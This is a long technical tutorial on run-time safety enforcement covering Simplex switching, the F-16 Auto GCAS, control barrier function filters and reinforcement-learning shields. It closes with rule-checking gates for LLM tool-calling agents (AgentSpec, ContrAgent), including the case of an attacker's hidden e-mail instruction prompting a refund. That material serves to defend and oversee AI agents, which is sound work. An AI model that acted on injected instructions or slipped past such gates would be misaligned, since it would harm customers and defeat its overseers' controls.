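An example from Hobbs and colleagues shows how much safe sets can differ in conservatism. A weight on a damped spring must keep both its position and its speed between −1 and 1. The safe set they derive from a stability proof covers about 69% of the permitted states, but following the system's trajectories shows that about 94% are safe. A monitor using the smaller set would therefore intervene unnecessarily in about a quarter of the permitted states.

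The activation conditions printed with this example have their inequalities reversed, so they would run the backup controller deep inside the safe set and the primary controller at its edge. Readers who want to program the example should use the algorithms later in the tutorial instead.

A simulation also tests only a finite number of moments, and the machine could break the constraint between two of them. Engineers can reduce this risk by using smaller time steps or adding a margin. If they are unsure of the model, they can simulate every outcome within stated limits instead of a single trajectory, but the system will then intervene earlier.

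### When the warehouse robot must switch

At 2 m/s, the robot needs a gap of 3.1 m to stop 0.5 m from a stationary person. This includes 0.3 s before the brakes take hold. If those 0.3 s start only when the monitor orders the stop, the team also has to allow for the time between the monitor's checks.

The monitor checks the gap every 0.1 s, and the robot can travel 0.2 m between checks. The monitor must therefore switch at any check where the gap is below 3.1 + 0.2 = 3.3 m. In the following run, the monitor predicts the gap at the next check and compares it with 3.1 m.

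| Time | Gap now | Gap at the next check | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.75 m | 3.55 m | Primary |
| 0.1 s | 3.55 m | 3.35 m | Primary |
| 0.2 s | 3.35 m | 3.15 m | Primary |
| 0.3 s | 3.15 m | 2.95 m | Backup |

The robot travels another 0.6 m before the brakes engage and 2.0 m while braking, so it stops 0.55 m from the person. A monitor that compared the current gap with 3.1 m would not have switched at the fourth check. It would have switched when the gap was 2.95 m, and the robot would have stopped only 0.35 m from the person.

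The monitor could reach the same decisions by simulating 0.1 s under the primary controller's command, 0.3 s of delay and 2 s of braking, and testing the gap at each step. For such a simple robot, the formula is easier to check and takes less computation. Simulation becomes worthwhile when the robot also has to turn, carry changing loads or drive on slopes.

Neither method protects against a wrong value for the braking deceleration. If dust halves the deceleration to 0.5 m/s² and the monitor still assumes 1 m/s², the robot in the table hits the person at about 1.2 m/s.

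The time between checks also affects the contract for people who walk toward the robot at 1.6 m/s. At the agreed limit of 1.5 m/s, the robot and the person move 0.31 m closer together between checks. This increases the required gap from 4.96 m to 5.27 m, beyond the scanner's range of 5 m. The team has to lower the speed limit to about 1.4 m/s or check more often.

### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

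The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rescued the unconscious student pilot over Arizona in 2016, is a Simplex system with a human as the primary controller. Its backup controller has a single manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at about five times the force of gravity.

The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if this recovery started now, and compares that path with a profile of the terrain plus a safety buffer. According to Edwards Air Force Base, home of the squadron that flight-tested the system, the recovery begins the instant the predicted path touches the profile. It continues until the aircraft is sure to clear the ground. A steep dive alone does not trigger the system, since pilots dive on purpose and can usually still pull out.

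Engineers could verify the manoeuvre in advance because it is always the same. It also matches what pilots learn in training, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this made pilots view the system more favourably.

#### Why preventing collisions came third

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. To do no harm, the recovery must not start during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem that supports Auto GCAS has failed, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it. To avoid interfering, the recovery must not start during a landing, and the pilot can switch the system off or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

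Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision imminent, would probably make pilots switch the system off. Making the system slightly more cautious would therefore give no protection if it led pilots to disable it.

The developers therefore needed a measure of "too early". They used the time available, which is the time left until a recovery started immediately would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated the recovery's timing and their own anxiety. From these results, the developers chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time available does not count as a nuisance, because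 an alert pilot would already have acted.

This balance is specific to fighter aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues contrast it with lift doors, where failing to detect a person is much worse than a false alarm because passengers can usually take the stairs. A warehouse robot is more like the lift, although workers may bypass a robot that keeps stopping for no reason.

The response to a failed subsystem also depends on the machine. The warehouse robot can stop when its monitor loses data, because stopping is usually harmless. The aircraft has no equally simple fallback. If Auto GCAS acted on data from a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It therefore does nothing when it detects such a fault, and the aircraft continues without protection.

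A case in Taiwan illustrates this dependence on other equipment. After an F-16 without Auto GCAS crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former instructor warned against blaming the missing system. He said Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed (NOWnews, *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？*, 2026).

#### The 2016 recovery and the record since

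In the Arizona incident, the instructor's three radio calls came at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. According to the aviation website Fighter Sweep, the automatic manoeuvre began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. At that speed, an aircraft covers about 1,100 feet per second. Less than 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and full recovery. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, reports that this was the system's fourth confirmed save.

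The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an official count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. In JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, an executive from the manufacturer credits the system with saving at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

These counts are good evidence that the system works in emergencies, but they do not include unnecessary activations or crashes that it failed to prevent. The development tests give some indication of reliability. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights in those tests without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS could prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, but the number of rescues alone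 cannot confirm this.

The system spread from the F-16 to the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin installing it on two more aircraft types.

### Handing control back

After the backup controller has acted, the decision logic needs a rule for returning control. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the monitor's test passes again, while a latched system waits for a separate release condition, so its decision logic has to record that the backup controller is active.

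Immediate return can make the system switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chatter. Suppose the warehouse robot follows a worker down an aisle at 1 m/s. With a check every 0.1 s, its threshold is 1.4 m. If the range finder's readings vary between 1.38 and 1.42 m, the decision logic may change controllers at every check. This switching is still safe in the model, but it wears out the brakes, shakes the load and makes the robot hard for people to predict.

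A common remedy is hysteresis, using different thresholds for taking control and giving it back. The robot could switch to the backup controller below 1.4 m and return only above 1.8 m. If the worker keeps walking at 1 m/s, the gap reaches 1.8 m about 1.2 s after the stop command, and the robot brakes once instead of several times a second. However, if the worker stops at a packing table, the gap stays below 1.8 m and the robot waits indefinitely. The robot therefore needs another way to resume, such as permission to drive away from the person. Hobbs and colleagues also mention blending the two controllers' commands near the boundary, which avoids the sudden change.

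Auto GCAS latches briefly, holding the manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course that clears the terrain, then returns control to the pilot. This works only if someone can take over. The Air Force Safety Center described two later rescues to Popular Science, in *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives*. In both, the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft.

Other systems wait for a human operator to assess the problem, or for a supervised restart of the computer, before returning control. Some never return it. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a recovery controller, which handles an emergency and then withdraws, from a reversionary controller, which finishes the job in a simpler way. If the warehouse robot's planner causes ten emergency stops in an hour, it would be sensible to let a simple controller drive the robot to its depot at walking pace.

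### Several hazards at once

A machine may need different responses to different hazards, and those responses can conflict. A robot that stops to avoid a person may be standing in the path of a forklift. A low-flying aircraft that dives to avoid another aircraft would hit the ground.

One solution is a combined system that considers all hazards before choosing a manoeuvre. In the low-flying example, it would discard every manoeuvre that would fly the aircraft into the ground and choose from the rest. Hobbs and colleagues note that this integration produces better decisions but greatly increases cost and development time.

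The alternative is to have a separate monitor and backup controller for each hazard and give the most urgent hazard priority. Engineers can then verify and replace each part individually. However, an aircraft that pulls up to avoid the ground may cross the boundary of its permitted area, because the boundary controller has to wait. The safety argument for each pair assumes that its response is carried out at once, so the team has to prove separately that the priorities are acceptable.

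ASTM F3269, a standard for aircraft, includes a design with several recovery functions and one switch. Its 2017 edition was the first ASTM standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. It calls for developers to bound how "complex functions", such as software they cannot verify by conventional means, affect the aircraft's behaviour. According to Hobbs and colleagues, most of the verification effort in this approach goes into the monitor, the decision logic and the recovery functions. Simple switching rules and planned manoeuvres keep that effort manageable. The 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more generally and also allows designs that filter commands instead of switching between controllers.

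### A separate safety system for a nuclear-inspection robot

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applies the same separation to robots built with ROS. Its robot, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini, inspects a nuclear waste store. Standard navigation software acts as the primary controller. A separate safety system contains functions that each enforce one requirement. The prototype has only one such function, which enforces the requirement that the robot must stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

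The safety function is a small program in Gwendolen, a language for agents that act on explicit beliefs and plans. When the laser scanner reports a distance below 5 cm, the agent acquires the belief "too close", and its only plan is to send a stop signal. A node between the navigation software and the motors normally forwards velocity commands. When it receives a stop signal, it sends a zero-velocity command instead.

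The researchers verified the two programs separately. A model checker confirmed this property of the agent:

G (too_close → F stopped)

They modelled the forwarding node's logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the node sends only zero velocity while a stop is requested and forwards commands unchanged otherwise. They then tested the whole system in simulation and in a laboratory with cones and barrels, some of which they moved during the run. The robot stopped in every laboratory case.

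These results support the architecture more than the safety of this robot. The requirement includes the word "immediately", but F sets no deadline, because the model checker cannot express explicit time. "Stopped" in the property is a belief that the agent adds after sending the signal, whether or not the wheels have stopped. The test environment printed in the paper never gives the agent the belief "too close". If the full version doesn't either, the property holds trivially.

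The 5 cm rule describes a constraint set, not a safe set. A robot with the warehouse robot's delay and brakes could stop within 5 cm only if it was moving slower than about 0.14 m/s. A practical version of the rule would need a threshold that depends on speed.

The paper also leaves open when the robot should return to normal driving. In its text, normal driving resumes when no new stop signals arrive, but in its Dafny model it resumes only after an explicit message cancels the stop. If the safety agent crashed just after stopping the robot, the robot would start driving again under the rule in the text. Under either rule, an agent that crashes earlier never sends a stop signal. Having the agent send a regular "still running" message, and stopping the robot whenever that message is missing, would solve both problems.

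Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their prototype is not fully independent, since the navigation software and the safety agent share the laser scanner and the computer. If the scanner misses an obstacle, both receive the same wrong data. They also note that stopping is not always safe, for example if the robot stops near a hazard. In simulation the safety system intervened so often that they had to adjust the navigation software.

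### When run-time assurance is unsuitable

A monitor, a switch and a second controller add cost, need their own tests, and introduce more parts that can fail or be attacked. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against run-time assurance if a simple controller can do the job, or if testing or exhaustive verification can provide enough confidence in the primary controller. They also say it may be needlessly complex where a failure would endanger neither people nor the mission. For example, a bumper switch would probably suit a cart that follows a fixed rail at 0.3 m/s better than a Simplex architecture would.

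The method also requires a hazard that engineers can define and a backup controller that is safe when the hazard arises. Benjumea and colleagues recommend their architecture for robots in bounded, structured environments, where a team can write explicit safety rules. If a robot can neither stop nor retreat safely, switching controllers will not prevent an accident, so the team has to change the machine, its speed or the place where it works.

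## Correcting single actions with filters and shields

If the warehouse robot comes up behind a worker too fast, a Simplex switch stops it, although braking gently a little earlier would have let it continue at the worker's pace. A safety filter instead sends the permitted command closest to the proposed one. Hobbs and colleagues attribute the growing use of run-time assurance partly to such filters, because their corrections are smooth and minimally invasive.

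Filters suit inputs that vary continuously, such as acceleration. When a system chooses from a short list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve, engineers can compute a shield. The shield blocks or replaces any action that would make a violation unavoidable.

### How a barrier function limits the input

The usual filter relies on a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey the theory. As the machine moves, h changes at a rate ḣ, which depends on the state x and the input u. The filter accepts only inputs for which

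ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x)

where γ is a positive rate constant. Far inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all. A quantity that obeys this rule can shrink no faster than h(0)e^(−γt), so it never becomes negative. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state, the machine has at least one input that meets the condition.

At each control step, the filter takes the primary controller's proposal u_des and solves

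minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x)

If u_des already meets the condition, it passes unchanged. The motion of most vehicles and robots depends linearly on the input, so this is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard solvers handle well.

### The filter on the warehouse robot

Suppose the robot drives at speed v toward a stationary person at distance d, its brakes deliver 1 m/s², and they take hold without delay. The margin left after braking to a stop is

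h = d − 0.5 − v²/2

The distance shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at the rate of the commanded acceleration u. Therefore

ḣ = −v − vu

With γ = 1 per second, the condition becomes −v − vu ≥ −h, or

u ≤ h/v − 1

At 2 m/s, the filter limits the acceleration as follows.

| Distance | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 m | 4 m | 1 m/s² |
| 4.5 m | 2 m | 0 |
| 3.5 m | 1 m | −0.5 m/s² |
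| 3.0 m | 0.5 m | −0.75 m/s² |
| 2.5 m | 0 | −1 m/s², full braking |

If the planner keeps commanding 2 m/s, the filter starts to brake at 4.5 m. The deceleration builds up to about 0.74 m/s² and then fades as the robot slowly approaches the 0.5 m limit. A switch would leave the robot at full speed until 2.5 m and then apply the brakes fully.

The rate constant determines how early the filter acts. With γ = 4 per second, the robot holds 2 m/s until 3.0 m and then brakes harder. With γ = 0.2 per second, it starts to slow down at 12.5 m, which would make the robot useless in a busy aisle. Some earlier methods required that h never fall. Under that rule, this robot would have to brake fully whenever it moved toward a person, even from 50 m away.

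The mathematics assumes that the filter recalculates the input continuously. Suppose it instead recalculates every 0.1 s. Starting from 3.5 m and 2 m/s, an acceleration of −0.5 m/s² held for 0.1 s brings h down to 0.901 m, below the 0.905 m that the condition permits. The shortfall is small here but grows with the time between calculations, so the designer has to add a margin.

A stationary robot needs separate treatment because the condition places no limit on u at v = 0. A robot standing exactly 0.5 m from someone could therefore accept a command to accelerate and creep forward until the next calculation. The permitted acceleration jumps at v = 0. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the filtered input changes without such jumps. For the robot, it would be enough to add a simple rule that forbids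 forward motion from a standstill unless h exceeds a few centimetres.

Ames and colleagues point out that the condition also helps the machine recover if noise or a modelling error pushes the state slightly outside the safe set. There, h is negative, and the condition forces it to rise until the state is back inside. This works only if the machine has braking power in reserve. At 2 m/s and h = −0.1 m, the filter requires a deceleration of 1.05 m/s², which these brakes cannot deliver. A careful team would therefore calculate h with a deceleration of perhaps 0.8 m/s² and keep the rest for recovery.

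### Finding the function

Most of the work lies in finding h. The obvious choice for the robot, h = d − 0.5, fails because its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the acceleration. The filter would have nothing to adjust. Ames and colleagues describe an extension, the exponential control barrier function, that limits the second derivative instead. With both of its rate constants set to 1, it gives

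u ≤ (d − 0.5) − 2v

At 2.5 m and 2 m/s, this formula requires a deceleration of 2 m/s², twice what the brakes can deliver, although full braking would still stop the robot in time. Anyone who uses the extension has to check its requirements against the machine's limits.

Another construction starts from an evading manoeuvre, such as full braking. For each state, h is the smallest value that the constraint function takes if the manoeuvre starts now. For the warehouse robot, the constraint function is d − 0.5, which is smallest during full braking when the robot stops, so h is exactly d − 0.5 − v²/2. A team with a verified backup controller therefore already has most of what it needs for a filter. But for more complicated machines, the program has to simulate the manoeuvre and estimate how h changes with every component of the state. Ames and colleagues warn that this becomes computationally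 challenging as the number of components grows.

If the equations of motion are polynomials, a solver can also search for a polynomial h. It has to alternate between two groups of unknowns, solving for one while holding the other fixed. Researchers have found barrier functions for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control this way. The resulting safe set can be smaller than necessary.

Ames and colleagues also report a theorem showing that, under mild conditions, if some controller can keep the machine inside a bounded set described by h, then h is a control barrier function on that set. The method can therefore be used for every achievable safe set of this kind, but it doesn't help find one.

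### When no input satisfies every constraint

A filter can enforce several barrier functions at once. In simulations that Ames and colleagues describe, a two-legged robot walks across stepping stones, where missing a foothold by a few centimetres would make it fall. One function keeps the swinging foot inside a large circle and another keeps it outside a smaller one, and together they guide the foot onto the stone.

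Constraints that are each reasonable can together leave no permitted input. Suppose the warehouse robot's acceleration must be at most −0.5 m/s² because a person is ahead, and at least −0.3 m/s² because a forklift is close behind. The optimisation then has no solution, and the solver returns an error instead of a command.

Performance goals do not cause this problem, because the designer can let the solver miss them at a penalty. Ames and colleagues do this for goals such as reaching a set speed, and keep the safety condition strict. Relaxing one of two safety conditions this way would mean deciding, through a numerical weight, whether to endanger the person or the forklift driver. A better remedy is to compute one safe set for both hazards, which would make the robot slow down before it gets caught between them. If that is too difficult, the team needs a fixed response for when the solver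 fails.

### Computing a shield as a game

For a system with finitely many states and actions, a program can compute the safe set exactly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats this task as a game between the system, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses everything else. The system wins if it never enters a forbidden state. The safe set is the winning region, which contains the states from which the system can win however the environment plays.

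Take a robot in a corridor with a wall at cell 0. Its speed is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step and can change by at most one from step to step. A state consists of the robot's cell and its current speed. The program works backward from the collision:

1. Mark every state in which the robot has reached the wall as lost.
2. Mark a state as lost if, for every speed the robot can choose, the environment has a response that leads to a lost state.
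3. Repeat the second step until it finds no new lost states. The remaining states form the winning region.

The first pass marks cell 1 at speed 2, because the robot can slow down only to speed 1, which takes it into the wall. The next pass marks no more states. The shield then permits an action only if it leads to a winning state. From cell 3 it forbids speed 2, which would take the robot to cell 1 at speed 2, where it could no longer avoid a collision. It permits speed 1 from cell 3, because the robot arrives at cell 2 and can stop.

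So far, each action has had only one possible outcome. Now suppose the floor is slippery, so that a moving robot may slide one cell further than intended. The shield has to keep the robot safe even if it slides at the worst moment.

| Speed | Nearest cell to the wall at which the shield permits it, dry floor | The same, slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |

The same procedure works for rules about time, because a program can combine the model of the system with an automaton for the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Whenever the inlet valve opens or closes, it must stay in that position for at least three seconds. While it is open, up to two litres a second flow in, and possibly none flow out. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since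 six more litres could arrive before the valve may close again. The game for this tank has 602 states.

A shield computed in this way is safe within the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. It always leaves at least one action available. These guarantees do not extend beyond the model. The construction counts any play in which the environment departs from the model as a win for the system, because the system has no obligations in that case. If engineers compute the corridor shield for a dry floor and somebody spills oil, the shield will still permit speed 2 from cell 4.

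The method's main limit is the number of states. A corridor of 100 cells with three speeds has 300 states. A warehouse floor of 100 by 100 cells, with three speeds and four directions, has 120,000. Adding one person who may stand in any cell raises this to 1.2 billion, and adding a second raises it to 12 trillion. Engineers therefore leave out whatever does not affect safety, such as the parcels on the robot, and group similar positions together. The grouping has to be conservative, which makes the shield stricter.

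### Training a learner behind a shield

In reinforcement learning, a controller called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. The agent tries unsafe actions as it learns, so an enforcer is useful even during training. Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. They tested the idea on four simulated tasks.

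| Task | Safety rule | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in two grid worlds | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent; in one of them, also no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | No violations, and usually faster learning |
| Car driving around a block | No crashes into walls | No crashes, while the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
| Submarine in the Atari game Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without rescued divers | No violations, and no change in the agent's performance |
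| Water tank | The rules above | The best policy in much less time |

These experiments established the approach, and every shield computation time the paper reports is a few seconds or less. But the models for the grid worlds were exact. In Seaquest, the agent received only the screen image, while the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator. A shield on a real submarine would have to rely on sensors, which can be wrong.

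Placing the shield after the agent can also make the agent dependent on it. When the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the training program must still record a reward for the action the agent requested. It can record the reward that the safe action earned, but an agent trained this way in the corridor might request speed 2 at every step and rely on the shield to brake. That agent would perform perfectly only while the shield was in place. The program can instead record a penalty, which teaches the agent to avoid the request. Alshiekh and colleagues caution that even a penalty does not guarantee that unsafe actions disappear from the final policy, so the shield has to stay in place after training under both options. A team should also log how often the shield intervenes, because an agent that needs correcting every few seconds has not learned the task, even if its score is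 high.

### Limiting the probability of harm

On the slippery floor, the shield treats a slide that happens once in a million steps the same as one that happens every time. In many real settings, every useful action carries some tiny risk, so a classical shield would block nearly everything. Researchers have therefore built shields that enforce rules such as "the probability of a crash stays below 5%".

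Early probabilistic shields compared each action with the safest one available and blocked it if it was much riskier. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that this does not guarantee a limit on the total risk. In one of their examples, the safest policy reaches a bad state with probability 10%, and the agent can twice take an additional 10% risk. Taking either risk alone raises the total to 19%, less than double the minimum, so a shield that tolerates a doubling permits both. Taking both raises the total to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

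Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can be both safe and fully permissive for every such rule. Suppose a random event sends a drone to one of two places with equal probability. In each place, one action is safe and the other always causes a crash, and the rule allows a crash probability of up to 50%. A drone that would take the dangerous action in only one of the places meets the rule, but a drone that would take it in both is certain to crash. The shield observes the drone in only one place, so its decision cannot be based on what the drone would have done in the other. It must therefore either block some drones that comply or let through some that don't.

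The solution is a shield that starts strict and then permits riskier choices one at a time, from logs or during operation, as long as the worst combination of permitted choices stays within the limit. An agent that ignored safety achieved the following results on a drone delivery task with a limit of 20%.

| Shield | Probability of reaching a bad state | Choices left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | All |
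| Classical | 0% | 20.7% |
| Earlier probabilistic rule | 24.0% | All |
| New shield, built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| New shield, built from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The new shields kept within the limit and blocked far less than the classical one. But for an agent that chose its actions at random on the same task, they were no more permissive than the classical shield, while the earlier rule left more choices unchanged and happened to stay within the limit. The shield built during operation handled only about 700 checks a second on this task, compared with 2,700 for the classical shield, though 700 is still plenty for a robot that needs ten. It may relax its rules only between runs, because Heck and colleagues prove that relaxing them during a run can let unsafe policies through, even if each version of the shield is safe by itself.

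Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the dilemma by making the agent commit itself in advance. Each state carries a risk budget q, the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. When the agent chooses an action, it also assigns a budget q(s′) to every possible next state s′. The shield accepts the choice only if

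Σ P(s′) q(s′) ≤ q

where P(s′) is the probability of reaching s′. No budget may be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state. With a budget of 50%, the drone in the example has to decide before the random event whether to assign 100% to the first place and 0% to the second, or to divide the risk in some other way. The shield then knows enough about the branch it will never observe.

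In their experiments, shielded agents stayed within their limits throughout training. The largest task was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states, even after the researchers left out the coins. Agents learned somewhat more slowly with a shield than without one, and much more slowly where the shortest route was also the dangerous one.

### Shields without a known model

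All these guarantees assume that the engineers know the probabilities. If they estimate a slide at 1% and the true figure is 3%, the shield enforces the wrong limit. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each estimate with a range that contains the true value with a stated confidence. They then design the shield for the worst case, as if the environment chose the values within these ranges as its move in the game. As more data arrive, the ranges narrow and the shield permits more actions. In their experiments, shields built on single estimates could violate the safety limit. The data have to come from earlier runs or a simulator, so engineers still need a safe way to collect them. The guarantee also assumes that the floor in service is as slippery as the one where the data were collected.

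Other methods do without the model but give a weaker guarantee. A shield that checks only one step ahead needs little information about its surroundings, but in the corridor it would permit speed 2 from cell 3, because the collision happens a step later. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) look further ahead by training a second component to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will end safely. In simulated navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer without reducing performance. *ProSh* (2025) describes an algorithm whose guarantee depends on the accuracy of a similar learned component, and its theory covers only environments without randomness. With either method, the safety of one learned component depends on another, which a team would have to verify separately before relying on it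 to enforce safety.

### When to filter and when to switch

A filter is the better choice for a machine that often has to work close to its limits, such as a warehouse robot that spends much of the day behind walking people. However, a filter does not plan, so a robot blocked by someone at a packing table will stay stopped as long as its planner keeps proposing to drive straight ahead.

A switch is easier to engineer than a filter. It needs one manoeuvre that works and a test of whether that manoeuvre is still possible, while a filter needs an accurate prediction of how every input changes h and a solver that finishes in time. A switch also suits cases where early correction would be a nuisance. For example, a filter with a small rate constant would resist a fighter pilot's deliberate dive long before the ground became a danger. After a sensor failure, a filter has little value because the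 nearest permitted command for a wrongly estimated state may be dangerous in the actual one, so a fixed response such as stopping is easier to justify.

Filtering and switching can also be combined, and the run-time layer that Zheng and colleagues propose for learned controllers can include both a verified safe controller and shielding. On the warehouse robot, a filter could handle ordinary encounters, and a switch could order full braking if the solver finds no solution or does not finish within 0.1 s. At a steady 2 m/s, the robot covers 0.2 m in that time, so the team would have to increase the 0.5 m in h to 0.7 m.

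## Enforcing constraints on software agents that call tools

Each of the refund agent's tool calls can usually wait while a gate, the enforcer in front of the tools, checks it, so there is no equivalent of a vehicle's braking distance to calculate. The difficulty is that the language model may generate any call the tools accept, because of a customer's request, a mistake or an attacker's message.

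### What a gate can check

A software agent works in a loop. The language model reads the conversation and writes either text for the user or a tool call, such as a refund of $240 on order 17. A surrounding program, the agent framework, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. The refund happens only when the framework runs the call. A gate that checks only these calls lets a team keep its rules when it changes models.

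| Information | Example of a test | When the gate has it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name and arguments | The refund is at most $42 | Before the call |
| Earlier calls and results | The approval system has returned an approval for this order | Before the call |
| Counters | The agent has made no more than two transfers | Before the call |
| Identity and permissions | This user may request refunds | Before the call |
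| Result of the current call | The payment service reports success | After the tool has run |

A gate can withhold a bad result from the model, but it cannot undo what the tool did to produce that result. It also has no record of why the model proposed a call, so it cannot distinguish a $240 refund made in response to a customer's complaint from one made because an attacker hid an instruction in an e-mail. The gate can also miss harmful advice in a reply to the customer, because the reply may not involve a tool call.

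### AgentSpec: a trigger, a check and a response

AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) presented in *AGENTSPEC*, is a language of trigger-condition-action rules for such a gate. In their example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The user's son is called Bob, but a new colleague may have the same name. This rule handles the risk:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
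enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is an attempt to call the transfer tool. The exclamation mark means "not", so the user has to confirm the transfer if the recipient is not a family member. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the language model re-examine its plan.

The rule is easy to read because the difficult part is in "is_to_family_member", a Python function that a programmer has to write and that is only as reliable as the list of relatives it uses. AgentSpec also has no temporal operators, so to require an approval before a refund, a programmer has to write a similar function that searches the history for the approval. A reviewer who reads only the rules will not see that requirement.

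Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three domains, first with rules they wrote by hand and then with rules written by OpenAI's o1 model.

| Domain | Test cases | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds | Intercepted over 90% of risky programs | Intercepted 87.26% |
| Robot that follows household instructions | 250 risky tasks | Prevented all hazardous actions | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall |
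| Automated driving | 8 scenarios that lead to traffic violations | Prevented violations in all 8 | Prevented violations in 5 |

The rules also blocked some harmless work. The robot completed 54.26% of the safe tasks with the rules, down from 58.62% without them.

In the published results, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the coding agent tried to run, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the rules flagged nothing. Wang and colleagues found that the programs in those categories did not contain the defect the instructions had asked for. They also judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run.

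Wang and colleagues developed the hand-written rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmarks. Perfect scores therefore show that AgentSpec can express and apply rules for known risks, but not that the rules would stop a hazard nobody had described. How far a rule extends beyond known cases depends partly on whether it lists what is allowed or what is forbidden. One rule stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything except listed objects, such as houseplants. It covered 96 risky tasks and would also protect an appliance that its writer had never heard of. A rule that lists forbidden commands, by contrast, lets through every dangerous command missing from the list.

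The rules written by o1 often failed for this reason. When the examples mentioned certain configuration files, its rules protected those files but not similar ones. One rule for the robot, about lighted candles, did not check whether the robot was holding one, and another banned pouring altogether. A rule for the car limited speed in fog and rain only in the fast lane. The robot's rules had a recall of 70.96%, so they missed about 29% of the risky tasks. The paper elsewhere gives the share of risky tasks stopped as 95.56%, but the two figures cannot both be correct.

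### ContrAgent: contracts over a whole session

The rule "approval before refund" needs the history of the session. ContrAgent, presented in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, expresses such rules as assume-guarantee contracts in finite-trace LTL. A team prepares a contract in these steps:

1. A language model drafts a formula from a policy document, with placeholders for the tests.
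2. A program replaces the placeholders with tests from a fixed list, such as "the agent calls the refund tool" or "the amount is at most 42".
3. The formula is turned back into English, and a person reviews it.
4. The formula becomes a finite automaton, which advances by one step for each call.

A separate step compares the dollar amount with the limit and passes only "true" or "false" to the automaton, which keeps the number of states finite. At run time, ContrAgent uses formula progression instead of building the whole automaton in advance.

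The paper's refund example requires an approval, forbids refunds before it and limits each refund to $42. In LTL the guarantee is

(¬refund U approve) ∧ G (refund → amount ≤ 42)

The gate would treat a sequence of proposals as follows.

| Proposed call | Approval on record? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $30 | No | Block |
| Obtain approval | No | Allow |
| Refund $50 | Yes | Block |
| Refund $42 | Yes | Allow |

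In the paper's example, the gate blocks a $50 refund before any money moves, removes it from the recorded trace and returns a message that names the contract and explains the problem. The message can also suggest a next step, so the model could learn from the first block that it needs approval.

This contract has two problems seen in earlier examples. An agent can make several $42 refunds on one approval. And because the contract uses U rather than W, every session without an approval violates it, even if the customer only asks about opening hours. The paper's appendix uses a form equivalent to W for a similar rule.

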